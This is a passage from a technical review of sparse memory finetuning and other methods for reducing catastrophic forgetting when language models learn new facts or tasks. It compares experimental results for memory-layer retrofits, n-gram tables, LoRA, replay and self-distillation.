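Full finetuning of the memory model, which removes all the restrictions, caused far more forgetting than any other version. Its NLL on GSM8K was 3.87, so high that it was left off the plot. If the NLL is an average per token, as is usual, the model's typical probability for a correct token had fallen to about 2 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent at an NLL of 1.5, the dense model's starting level.

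Next, they trained only the memory values but let each batch change every slot it read. The model learned the facts about as well as with the full method and forgot more, though the damage was small enough to fit on the plot. So on GSM8K at least, most of the protection seems to come from leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and choosing which slots to update reduces forgetting further. That would fit Han, Song and Park's earlier finding that changes to the output embeddings cause much of the forgetting in some settings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the ablation includes full finetuning of the memory model at only one learning rate. A lower rate might have caused less forgetting but also less learning.

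Lin and colleagues then tested whether the ranking needs the background corpus. They ranked slots only by how often the model read them on the new batch, with no penalty for slots that ordinary text also uses. With a large enough $t$ (above 500 for this task), this could teach the facts as well as TF-IDF did, but the model forgot more. With fewer slots, raw counts fell further behind TF-IDF.

When $t$ is small, general-purpose slots like slot A in the earlier worked example can dominate a ranking by raw counts. Updating them harms other abilities and probably makes the new facts overwrite one another, because every later batch reads and changes the same slots.

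Finally, they replaced the usual background corpus, DCLM web text, with the TriviaQA questions. The model learned about as well but forgot significantly more, because a background of trivia doesn't protect the slots that matter for other kinds of text.

Using NaturalQuestions as the background corpus gave about the same results as using DCLM, even though NaturalQuestions contains the questions the model must still be able to answer. Lin and colleagues point out that TF-IDF mainly protects slots that many questions share. A slot that holds the answer to one NaturalQuestions item appears in few background batches, so it gets little protection. They suggest that a different formula, which gives more weight to any slot used even once, might preserve such answers better. The similar results also suggest that a sample of general web text is enough, so developers don't need to know in advance which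 abilities someone will test. But the sample here came from the model's own pretraining data, which a developer working with someone else's model may not have.

### How fair was the comparison?

The memory model already scored better than the dense model before any finetuning. On GSM8K, its NLL after learning the facts was still below 1.5, the dense model's level before learning any. In separate models with 1.3 billion base parameters, Berges and colleagues found that adding one memory layer raised the score from 7.76 to 9.83 on NaturalQuestions and from 32.64 to 39.47 on TriviaQA.

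The head start doesn't inflate the 11 per cent, since each percentage is relative to the model's own starting score. It does help the memory model in a plot of final scores, where its points start further along both axes. It also makes it less certain that the two models learned about equally well. If the memory model of Lin and colleagues was ahead on TriviaQA by the same proportion as the one in the earlier study, it began at about 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the dense model. It would then have needed a gain of 0.27 to reach 0.7, while the dense model needed 0.34. The best check on whether the head start explains the reduced forgetting is the ablation with full finetuning, in which the memory model still forgot badly, so a better starting point doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

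The main comparison also used different optimizers, with SGD for sparse memory finetuning and AdamW for LoRA and full finetuning. This is defensible because each method got the optimizer that suited it. LoRA and full finetuning both passed 0.7 on TriviaQA with AdamW and never reached it with SGD. But some of the gap between 71 and 11 per cent may come from the optimizer. With SGD, the best LoRA run fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, a drop of about 36 per cent, although it also learned less. The learning rates in the appendix then jump from 0.2, where LoRA was still improving, to 2, where it collapsed. A rate in between might have taught it more, but the published runs don't show how much it would then have forgotten. Sparse memory finetuning still seems to forget less, since it also forgot less than the others when all three used AdamW, but the exact ratio is less reliable.

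A more serious gap is that Lin and colleagues did not include replay of old data as a baseline. In *continual learning problem*, Lin compares replay over a lifetime of learning to rereading every book you have ever read each time you write code. Lin also notes that modern models go through several rounds of training on different data, which complicates the choice of what to replay. These objections are reasonable for a model that learns for years, but much weaker for a run of 1,000 facts, where adding some web text to each batch would have taken little extra compute. The experiments therefore show that sparse memory finetuning forgets less than unprotected full finetuning and LoRA, but not that it forgets less than finetuning with replay, which a careful developer would already use.

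The wording of the training text can matter as much as the method. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA to teach 20 invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. The final model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts when they trained on a repeated statement of each fact, and 46 per cent when they trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and short scenarios. In a follow-up, they taught one fact and then ten more, and varied the wording separately for the first fact and the later ones. Varying the wording of the later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 percentage points, while varying the wording of the first fact made no clear difference.

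Lin and colleagues gave every method paraphrases, so this doesn't bias their comparison in an obvious way. But O'Neill and colleagues used a wider mix of examples than paraphrases, and such a mix might also have reduced LoRA's 71 per cent. That is only a guess, because one study measured forgetting of facts from earlier in the same sequence and the other measured forgetting of knowledge from pretraining.

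A lower score also doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Training had made the original statement more probable, and in the median case the model kept 69 per cent of that increase. Some of the lost NaturalQuestions answers may also remain in the model's parameters, even though it no longer produces them. This hardly matters to a user who wants an answer, but it matters much more to someone who wants to delete a fact, because a model can fail a test on the fact while still storing most of what it learned.

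### A small model and factual questions

All the results come from one size of model and from tasks about facts. Lin expects larger models to benefit more, on the theory that small ones have to store many unrelated things in the same parameters and that a larger model with a larger memory could work with even sparser updates. The experiments don't test this. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that for facts alone, a developer could instead let the model look up documents (retrieval-augmented generation). They ultimately hope for models that improve at skills such as coding through experience, but they haven't yet shown that changing a few slots can teach a skill.

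Even for facts, the tests measure little beyond recall. A model may state a fact and still fail to use it. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on repeated statements. These models scored 26 to 28 points higher when the grader accepted any answer that contained the fact than when the answer also had to address the question. When the training examples were varied, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. The paraphrases in the TriviaQA experiment may have had a similar benefit, but an F1 score on the original questions doesn't measure it.

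The sequence of facts was also short for a method meant for continual learning. A thousand facts may leave much of a million-slot table untouched, and facts are more likely to need the same slots as the table fills. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* gives some reason for concern. It reports that training only the rows of an n-gram memory table left general abilities nearly intact, but the newly learned tasks interfered with one another.

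The study does not seem to have been peer reviewed. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* still cited it as a preprint a year after it appeared, although citations often lag behind publication. Independent tests are therefore important. Gupta and colleagues ran one on a model with about 494 million parameters, to which they added memory layers after pretraining.

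## Does the method work in other models?

Sparse memory finetuning needs a model with a memory layer, and most released models don't have one. Lin and colleagues used a model pretrained with memory, but few developers can afford to pretrain their own. The alternative is to add memory layers to a finished model. Four researchers at the University of Michigan have tried this twice on a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Other groups have worked with n-gram memory tables, which can be updated in a similar way without ranking slots.

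### Adding memory to a finished model

A retrofit has three stages:

1. Insert new, untrained memory layers into a few blocks of the model.
2. Train the memory layers on general text, with the rest of the model frozen, until the model works normally again.
3. Finetune on the new material, changing only the values of the selected slots.

The second stage trains the keys and the query network as well as the values, so the developer has to count background reads after this stage.

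The new layer can either replace the block's feedforward layer or work alongside it. Replacement throws away whatever the feedforward layer had learned, and the second stage has to make up for the loss. The additive design keeps the original layer and computes

$$\text{FF}(h) + \alpha \cdot \text{mem}(h)$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, FF is the original feedforward layer, mem is the memory layer and $\alpha$ is a scale. Gupta and colleagues start $\alpha$ at 0.01, so the untrained memory barely disturbs the model. The price is size. In their model, additive memory adds about 10.5 per cent to the parameter count, compared with 2.6 per cent for replacement. *STAPLE* (2026), which adds tables indexed by token to finished models, also keeps the original feedforward computation. Its new entries start at zero, so they have no effect until training changes them.

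A retrofitted memory also holds different knowledge from a pretrained one. The slots in Lin and colleagues' model were trained during pretraining, so they held some of the knowledge that the method was supposed to protect. In an additive retrofit, the original layers hold the old knowledge and never change, and the slots hold only what they learned in the second stage. Further training can then do harm mainly by making the memory add unhelpful output when the model processes ordinary text. This probably makes forgetting easier to avoid, so a retrofit is a weaker test of whether the ranking protects the right slots.

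### Two studies of a small Qwen model

In the April 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers in blocks 8, 12 and 16 with memory layers. They trained the new layers on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and compared sparse updates with full finetuning. They report that the model learned the target task faster and forgot less with sparse updates.

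However, the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the experiment. In one, recovery on 20,000 OpenAssistant samples is followed by finetuning on 1,000 HellaSwag examples. In the other, recovery on 10,000 samples is followed by finetuning on 1,000 TriviaQA examples. The results appear only as graphs, which the text describes as showing the recovery phase although their captions refer to finetuning. The model also learned little with full finetuning, which worked well in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so the full finetuning settings may have been poor. The study is better evidence that a retrofit can be built than that it reduces forgetting.

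The May study, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, is much clearer. Gupta and colleagues added the three memory layers described earlier (in blocks 6, 12 and 18, with 16,384 slots each) to the same model. They trained these layers on 50,000 OpenAssistant responses for two passes. They then finetuned for three passes on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions. Each step could change 512 slots per layer, or about 3 per cent. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same questions with LoRA and with full finetuning.

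They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA, where an answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted form of the right one, and by perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The table gives averages over several random seeds, with changes from the base model in brackets.

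| Method | MedMCQA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Replacement, KL | 35.4 (+1.0) | 16.58 | 17.9 (−7.7) |
| Replacement, TF-IDF | 35.5 (+1.1) | 16.50 | 20.7 (−4.9) |
| Additive, KL | 36.9 (+2.5) | 12.72 | 25.2 (−0.4) |
| Additive, TF-IDF | 34.6 (+0.2) | 12.77 | 25.5 (−0.1) |
| Additive, trainable scale, KL | 37.8 (+3.4) | 13.14 | 22.3 (−3.3) |
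| Additive, trainable scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 (+2.5) | 13.46 | 24.5 (−1.1) |
| LoRA | 39.0 (+4.6) | 15.47 | 19.3 (−6.3) |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 (+5.4) | 18.91 | 16.3 (−9.3) |

Replacement failed. It raised perplexity by about 26 per cent and lowered TriviaQA scores by five to eight points, while improving scores on the medical questions by only about one point. LoRA learned four times as much and raised perplexity less. The two replacement runs ended with almost the same perplexity, which suggests that much of the damage came from removing the original layers rather than from the choice of slots. Berges and colleagues showed that memory layers can replace feedforward layers when a model has them throughout pretraining. Here, two passes over 50,000 chat responses were evidently too little training to make up for the loss of three pretrained layers.

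The method did best with additive memory and the KL rule, gaining 2.5 points on MedMCQA, about half as much as LoRA or full finetuning. Neither measure of forgetting got meaningfully worse. But the gain is 25 more correct answers out of 1,000, and the sampling error on such a score is about 1.5 points, although some of that should cancel out if every method answered the same questions. This was also the best of six sparse versions, so a developer choosing one in advance could easily have picked a worse one. LoRA and full finetuning were each reported in only one version.

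One of those versions, plain additive memory with the original TF-IDF rule, gained only 0.2 points, so its excellent retention means little. The same rule gained 2.5 points when training could also adjust the scale $\alpha$. So TF-IDF can be useful in a retrofit, but its success seems to depend on training $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with ranking slots.

The trainable scale with KL gained 3.4 points, the closest to LoRA's gain, and lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. It lost less per point gained than LoRA did, but much more than the plain KL version. LoRA and full finetuning each ran at a single learning rate, so the table doesn't show how much they would have forgotten if they had learned less.

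TF-IDF retained more TriviaQA accuracy than KL in all three designs. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because KL keeps selecting the slots that a batch reads most heavily. If those slots also hold factual knowledge, repeated updates could damage it. KL gave lower perplexity in the two additive designs, but slightly higher perplexity in the replacement design.

### What the retrofit itself may have contributed

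Additive memory ended with a lower perplexity than the base model. Training on medical exam questions is unlikely to make a model better at predicting Wikipedia articles, and the TF-IDF version improved almost as much even though it learned practically no medicine. The improvement may come from the extra parameters and the training on OpenAssistant, neither of which LoRA or full finetuning had.

This makes the amount of forgetting hard to measure. Suppose the second stage brought perplexity down from 13.15 to 12.4, and the medical training then raised it to 12.7. The model would have forgotten something, but a comparison with the original model would show an improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to report scores from between the second and third stages. They acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of local updates from that of the retrofit.

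The Michigan researchers also didn't repeat Lin and colleagues' ablation in which training could change every slot that a batch read, so their results could come mostly from the frozen original layers and the small added branch rather than from sparse slot selection. That would weaken the claim that sparse slot selection protects a retrofitted model, but not the practical advice to keep the feedforward layer and add memory beside it.

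*Lngram* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about frozen layers. It describes adding a related kind of memory to Qwen3-1.7B and training it on specialised material. Scores on general tests fell with every method, including the one that froze the original model and trained only the new memory. Freezing protects the old parameters, but the new memory still affects the model's output and can do so where it isn't wanted.

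### Writing a user's facts into an n-gram table

N-gram memory tables avoid the problem of choosing slots, because the text itself determines which rows the model reads. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier uses of this property, one to personalise a model and the other to adapt a model to a subject area. Both test the idea behind sparse memory finetuning, that a model can learn something new in a few addressed parameters without disturbing the rest. They are not examples of that method, because they don't rank slots against a background corpus.

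Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, stored personal facts in this way. No model with trained Engram tables was public at the time, so Li pretrained four, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. To store someone's favourite spice, the method finds the rows for the last two and last three tokens of "My favorite spice is", about 16 rows in all, and adjusts their values until the model predicts the right spice. Each user has a separate set of altered rows, which the server puts into the table for that user's request and removes afterwards.

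Li compared altering rows with giving each user a LoRA adapter. Li tested both on the largest model with 20 invented users, and measured damage in bits per byte, the model's average loss on each byte of unrelated text. The base model scored 0.73. LoRA raised this by 1.78 on average, more than tripling it, while the altered rows raised it by 0.00005. Averaged over three seeds, the ratio was about 33,000 to one.

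The tiny number is more informative than the large one. The altered rows can't affect text for which the model never reads them, so the design should produce a result close to zero. The large number depends on how intensively the LoRA adapter was trained, and 1,500 steps per fact is a lot for a small model. In a separate test, Li used a different training recipe to add LoRA adapters to four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their average scores rose on questions that required reasoning about the user's facts. The ratio of 33,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much harm LoRA would do in a larger model.

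The precise addressing also limits what the model can do with a fact. The model misses a fact stored under "My favorite spice is" when the question ends in "I love the spice", unless someone has stored it under that wording too. It has even more trouble combining facts. Li stored 63 pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and asked questions that needed both. The model could recall 99.2 per cent of the facts individually. It answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly when they happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9 per cent when it had to connect the two facts itself.

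Facts can also interfere with one another. With 1,000 facts stored for one user, the model's first choice was correct only 35 per cent of the time, even though the facts occupied less than 1 per cent of the table. When each fact had its own rows, recall stayed at or above 98 per cent. Li concludes that rows active in the same computation interfere, and that neither a larger model nor a larger table would solve this.

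### Adapting a model to a subject area

In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added n-gram tables to the already trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are about eight and sixteen times as large as the Michigan model. Their method, Engram Adapter, freezes the original model and trains 12 new tables of 90,007 rows each, along with the parts that connect them to four of the model's layers.

The adapter is meant to be inactive on unrelated text. Each row has a flag that records whether it was ever read during training. Four hash functions map each n-gram to four rows, and the model ignores all four unless every one of their flags is set. A gate then scales the output of the rows that pass this check.

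On the 4-billion-parameter model, training the adapter on 1,000 examples from AG-News, a task of sorting news articles by subject, raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.9 per cent. LoRA at rank 32 raised it to 90.2 per cent. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 53.7 per cent to 55.8 with the adapter and 57.1 with LoRA. The adapter preserved general abilities slightly better on most tests, but LoRA at this setting forgot little. After training on AG-News, the model solved 65.3 per cent of a set of Python programming problems with the adapter and 64.9 per cent with LoRA, down from 66.8 per cent before training.

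The difference was much larger on the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 10,000 news examples. The other three columns are held-out tasks: medical questions, school science questions and legal reasoning.

| Method | AG-News (%) | MedMCQA (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | LegalBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5 | 55.5 | 89.8 | 71.9 |
| LoRA, usual learning rate | 90.3 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 44.7 |
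| LoRA, one tenth of that rate | 87.0 | 57.3 | 89.7 | 61.1 |
| Engram Adapter | 86.5 | 56.8 | 89.5 | 72.5 |

The LoRA run in the third row learned the news task about as well as the adapter did, but it lost almost 11 points on LegalBench, while the adapter lost nothing. The adapter's whole advantage comes from LegalBench, since both LoRA runs did slightly better than the adapter on the other two held-out tasks. Each method had only one run on this model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

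The adapter did not work quite as its design suggests. In the two least separate pairings of adapter and unrelated task, it became active at 26 to 28 per cent of token positions, but its output there was only about 0.08 per cent of the size of the vector it was added to. Hou and Wang attribute the small output to the gate and the step that projects the retrieved rows into the model. However, the gate averaged between 0.6 and 0.7, which cuts the output by only about a third, so the output must be small mainly because the rows contribute little. Small outputs can still change answers. The adapter trained on news changed 7.6 per cent of the model's answers to medical questions, and accuracy stayed level only because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

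The prompts may also have helped. Hou and Wang ended every AG-News prompt with "Based on the article, choose its category." so that the lookup would match near the answer. Those words match the same rows for every article, so the adapter may have learned to respond partly to the instruction as well as to the vocabulary of news. A user who phrased the request differently might benefit less.

### Larger models and other kinds of learning

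Several of these experiments show similar trade-offs. The best sparse version of the Michigan model learned about half as much as LoRA, and Engram Adapter usually learned less than LoRA. *Delta N-gram* (2026), a follow-up to *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, lists weak learning as a drawback of training only the table, along with the interference between tasks mentioned earlier. However, Lin and colleagues did not find weaker learning when they taught single facts to a model pretrained with its memory. Pretraining may give the rest of the network time to learn how to use the slots, but no experiment has yet compared a pretrained memory with a retrofitted one in the same model.

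As of October 2026, no published study appears to have replicated sparse memory finetuning on a model larger than the original. The DeepSeek model described earlier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the one in the Michigan studies. Updates to n-gram tables have been tested on a larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. Cai and colleagues rewrote facts in its table, and the model kept most of its general abilities after thousands of edits. This is encouraging for large tables, but their method chooses and calculates its updates differently from sparse memory finetuning.

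Sparse memory finetuning also appears to be untested as a way to teach a model to write code, reason better or learn from its own experience as an agent. The closest test is MedMCQA, since exam questions can require more than recall, but the gain of 2.5 points could come from medical facts or from practice with the question format. Hou and Wang included code, translation and legal reasoning only to measure forgetting. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a memory layer that rewrites its active slots as the model reads. The layer helped with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but it was meant to remember the current text rather than to give the model a lasting skill.

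The best hint about skills comes from Li, who taught one shared LoRA adapter to reason from facts and combined it with each user's altered rows. On one seed, this combination answered 44 per cent of indirect questions, compared with 23 per cent for the rows alone and 6 per cent for a separate LoRA per user. The rows supplied the facts, but the reasoning had to come from the shared adapter, which affects every input. The adapter also raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.39 bits per byte.

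## How does it compare with other ways to limit forgetting?

Researchers have tested sparse memory finetuning directly against LoRA and full finetuning. No published study seems to have tested it directly against replay, self-distillation or reinforcement learning, which also reduce forgetting. Any ranking of it against those three has to rely on separate experiments with different models and tasks.

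### Comparing runs that learned the same amount

A method that learns half as much as LoRA should be compared with a LoRA run that also learned half as much, which a developer can produce by stopping LoRA early or lowering its learning rate. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the best sparse version gained 2.5 points on medical questions and lost 0.4 on TriviaQA, while LoRA gained 4.6 and lost 6.3. If LoRA's losses had grown in proportion to its gains, it would have lost about 3.4 points by the time it had gained 2.5. The sparse version would still have lost less on TriviaQA, but by about 3 points instead of 5.9.

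Losses and gains often don't grow together, though. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a task of classifying opinions in Chinese social media posts. They used full finetuning and varied only the learning rate. The table gives averages over two runs. Its last column, retention, is the share of previously correct answers on four held-out tasks that were still correct after training.

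| Learning rate | Gain on new task (points) | Mean change on held-out tasks (points) | Change on worst held-out task (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7 |
| $10^{-6}$ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9 |

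The gain differed widely between the two runs at $3 \times 10^{-7}$, so that row is weak evidence about learning. The lowest rate did better than the others on every measure. A researcher who had tried only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ would have concluded that full finetuning learns this task but causes a lot of forgetting, when a lower rate learned slightly more with almost no forgetting. The single-rate baselines in Gupta and colleagues' study may have the same problem.

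Another approach is to train every run to the same loss on the new text and then measure the forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues did this in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), using small models trained on English and then on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, with diminishing returns, but needed proportionally more steps. In a separate test with the same low learning rate for every method, LoRA learned less than full finetuning and forgot more. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full finetuning, so the test may have been unfair to it, but it does show that a method can forget a lot while learning little.

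### What an average can hide

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 256 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, then tested it on 512 questions from each of four other tasks. Of these 2,048 questions, about 73 (3.56 per cent) went from right to wrong and about 74 (3.61 per cent) went from wrong to right. Because the gains offset the losses, average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points and did not reveal the forgetting.

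Retention counts only the losses:

$$\text{Retention} = 100 \times \frac{\text{questions answered correctly both before and after}}{\text{questions answered correctly before}}$$

If a model starts with 70 per cent of its answers correct and 3.56 per cent of all the questions go from right to wrong, its retention is about 95 per cent. Some of the loss may be due to chance, because two of the four tasks offer only two options per question. A model that guesses on those tasks will be right half the time, and a small change to its weights can flip its guesses. Cho and colleagues don't correct for this, so retention can overstate the loss of knowledge, while average accuracy can understate it.

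The forgetting scores for sparse memory finetuning are net scores too. A drop of 0.4 points on TriviaQA could mean that the model lost very few correct answers, or that it lost many and gained nearly as many. Guesses are rarely right on open-ended trivia, so retention would be quite informative there. It would also be easy to calculate, since it needs only the answers from before and after training.

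### Lost answers that come back

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study spurious forgetting, in which a model stops giving an answer that it still stores. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As training continued, recall of A partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, and then slowly declined.

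To explain this, they built a much simpler model in which each fact has a key (a vector for its subject) with a shared part and an individual part:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The answers to A come from one half of the vocabulary, and the answers to B and to the new facts come from the other half. Early in training, nearly every new fact pushes the model towards the second half. Because all keys share $\mu$, this push also moves the internal vectors of the old facts, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The model then ranks answers from the wrong half above the correct ones for questions about A. Even when performance on A is at its lowest, the model still ranks the correct answer first among those in A's half for most facts in A.

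The recovery depends on normalization, the step that rescales each vector to a standard size. As the common shift grows, this rescaling shrinks the part of the vector that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing one direction from each weight update.

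This complicates the idea of stopping LoRA early. A run could be stopped at the bottom of a temporary collapse, so it would be better to test at several points. Sparse memory finetuning avoids updating slots that the model reads for nearly all text, and these may play a role similar to the shared part of the keys. If so, some of its advantage over LoRA could come from avoiding losses that are reversible anyway. Nobody seems to have checked this by trying to recover the answers that each method lost.

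### Replay without the old data

Replay adds a second term to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first term measures the model's error on the new data, the second penalises changes on old data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old data counts. A developer who doesn't have the old data can use text generated by the model instead. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before training and sample text from it. One version of the penalty trains the model to predict this text token by token. A better version uses the KL divergence to keep all the model's next-token probabilities close to the frozen copy's.

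They tested this by teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as medical abstracts and Python code. With the KL penalty on these passages, it learned Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty worked just as well on text from another model's pretraining data. Training on that text with ordinary token prediction, however, caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

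Cho and colleagues taught C-STANCE to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in four ways. All four gained between 27.7 and 27.9 points, so their forgetting can be compared at equal learning. Without replay, accuracy on four held-out tasks fell by an average of 4.3 points. Rehearsing a single old task barely helped, as accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. Rehearsing four old tasks with real examples instead raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and using questions and answers written by the model raised it by 1.1. The held-out tasks were never rehearsed, but some resembled the rehearsed tasks. For example, both groups included arithmetic word problems, so the result may not extend to very different abilities.

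Retention was less complete than these averages suggest. After training on MedQA with self-generated replay of the same four tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 96.0 per cent of its correct answers on the held-out tasks, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 88.7 per cent. Replay can also reduce learning if it replaces new examples. In a run limited to 256 examples, using 59 of them for self-generated replay reduced the drop on the worst held-out task from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but also reduced the gain on MedQA from 1.17 to 0.49 points. In such cases, replay, like sparse memory finetuning, needs to be compared with a plain run with an equally small gain.

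Replay has worked on larger models than sparse memory finetuning has. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a recipe that combined a small amount of replay with a planned rise in the learning rate, which let models of up to 10 billion parameters learn from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. Replay also works with any language model, with or without a memory layer. But in most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues process a batch of replay text alongside every batch of new text, which roughly doubles the computation per training step.

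Replay can't add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without this loss. Many small commercial models have also been trained on very many tokens per parameter. Memory slots add capacity, so such models might benefit from using slots and replay together. The two methods are compatible because replay changes the training objective, while slot selection limits which parameters are updated.

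### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary finetuning makes a model copy text that someone else wrote. Self-distillation finetuning has it learn from its own answers instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, which is an expert's answer to that question. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The basic objective is

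$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's, although in practice a version with the two swapped worked best.

The teacher usually solves the problem in its own style rather than repeating the demonstration, so the student has less to change. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a task of choosing software tools, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model solved 42 per cent of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from those of the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model finetuned directly on the demonstrations. These figures describe the target that the student trains towards, not the student after training.

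When they taught one model three skills in a row, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary finetuning made the model worse at each skill once training moved to the next. They also taught facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, and report that self-distillation led to better learning and less forgetting than ordinary finetuning. That test is similar to Lin and colleagues' document experiment, so the two methods could easily be compared on the same documents.

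Self-distillation depends on the model making good use of a demonstration, so it may not work for very small models. It can also change the model more than necessary. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises the basic method for making the model match the teacher's prediction fully at every token, when it could move only part of the way towards it.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but uses a reward in place of a teacher. The model writes several answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common version also penalises distance from the current model $\pi_k$, and its ideal result is

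$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(y,x)/\beta\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, one correct answer 30 per cent and a differently worded correct answer 10 per cent. With a reward of 1 for either correct answer and $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are about 36, 48 and 16 per cent. The model becomes more accurate, and the first wording remains three times as likely as the second. Finetuning on the second wording alone would push it towards 100 per cent, changing the model's style along with its accuracy.

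The same formula shows why reinforcement learning is a weak alternative for teaching facts. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a model that hasn't been trained on an invented fact will almost never produce it. Reinforcement learning suits skills that the model can already perform some of the time. It also doesn't fully prevent forgetting. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, lost some abilities during reinforcement learning, and that its developers limited the loss by mixing in pretraining data, which is a form of replay.

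### Other sparse designs

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, extend this idea to attention. Their model, Nestor, divides each block of layers into eight columns, each with its own attention layers and experts, and each token uses some of the columns. They prove that, in a simplified version where each token uses only one column, training on one kind of text leaves the columns for other kinds unchanged.

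The benefit in real models was modest. Researchers trained Nestor, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on books, mathematics, code and German, and measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the original text. All three learned about equally well. Nestor forgot 3 per cent less than the mixture-of-experts model and about 20 per cent less than the dense model. Replay had a much larger effect than architecture in this experiment. When a quarter of the training text came from the original data, forgetting fell by about 70 per cent in all three models, although they also learned about 6 per cent less.

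This doesn't show that memory slots would help equally little. Tokens in Nestor use three to eight of its eight columns, depending on the block, and training could change everything except the routers that assign tokens to columns and experts. Sparse memory finetuning changes a far smaller part of the model at each step. Chu and colleagues cite sparse memory finetuning as related work but don't compare it with Nestor.

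Very fine separation may also have a drawback. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, found that models with n-gram memory tables overfit suddenly when they see the same text again. Because the table gives each short phrase its own rows, the model can memorise what followed a rare phrase in training without other text correcting it. They further trained a model with such a table for five passes on small collections of code and mathematics. The loss on unseen text ended 0.92 and 0.68 nats above the training loss. With the table frozen, the gaps were 0.20 and 0.16. Memory layers choose their slots by context, so they may be less prone to this overfitting, but the result is a good reason to test learning on new wording as well as on the training text.

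### New experts or an outside store?

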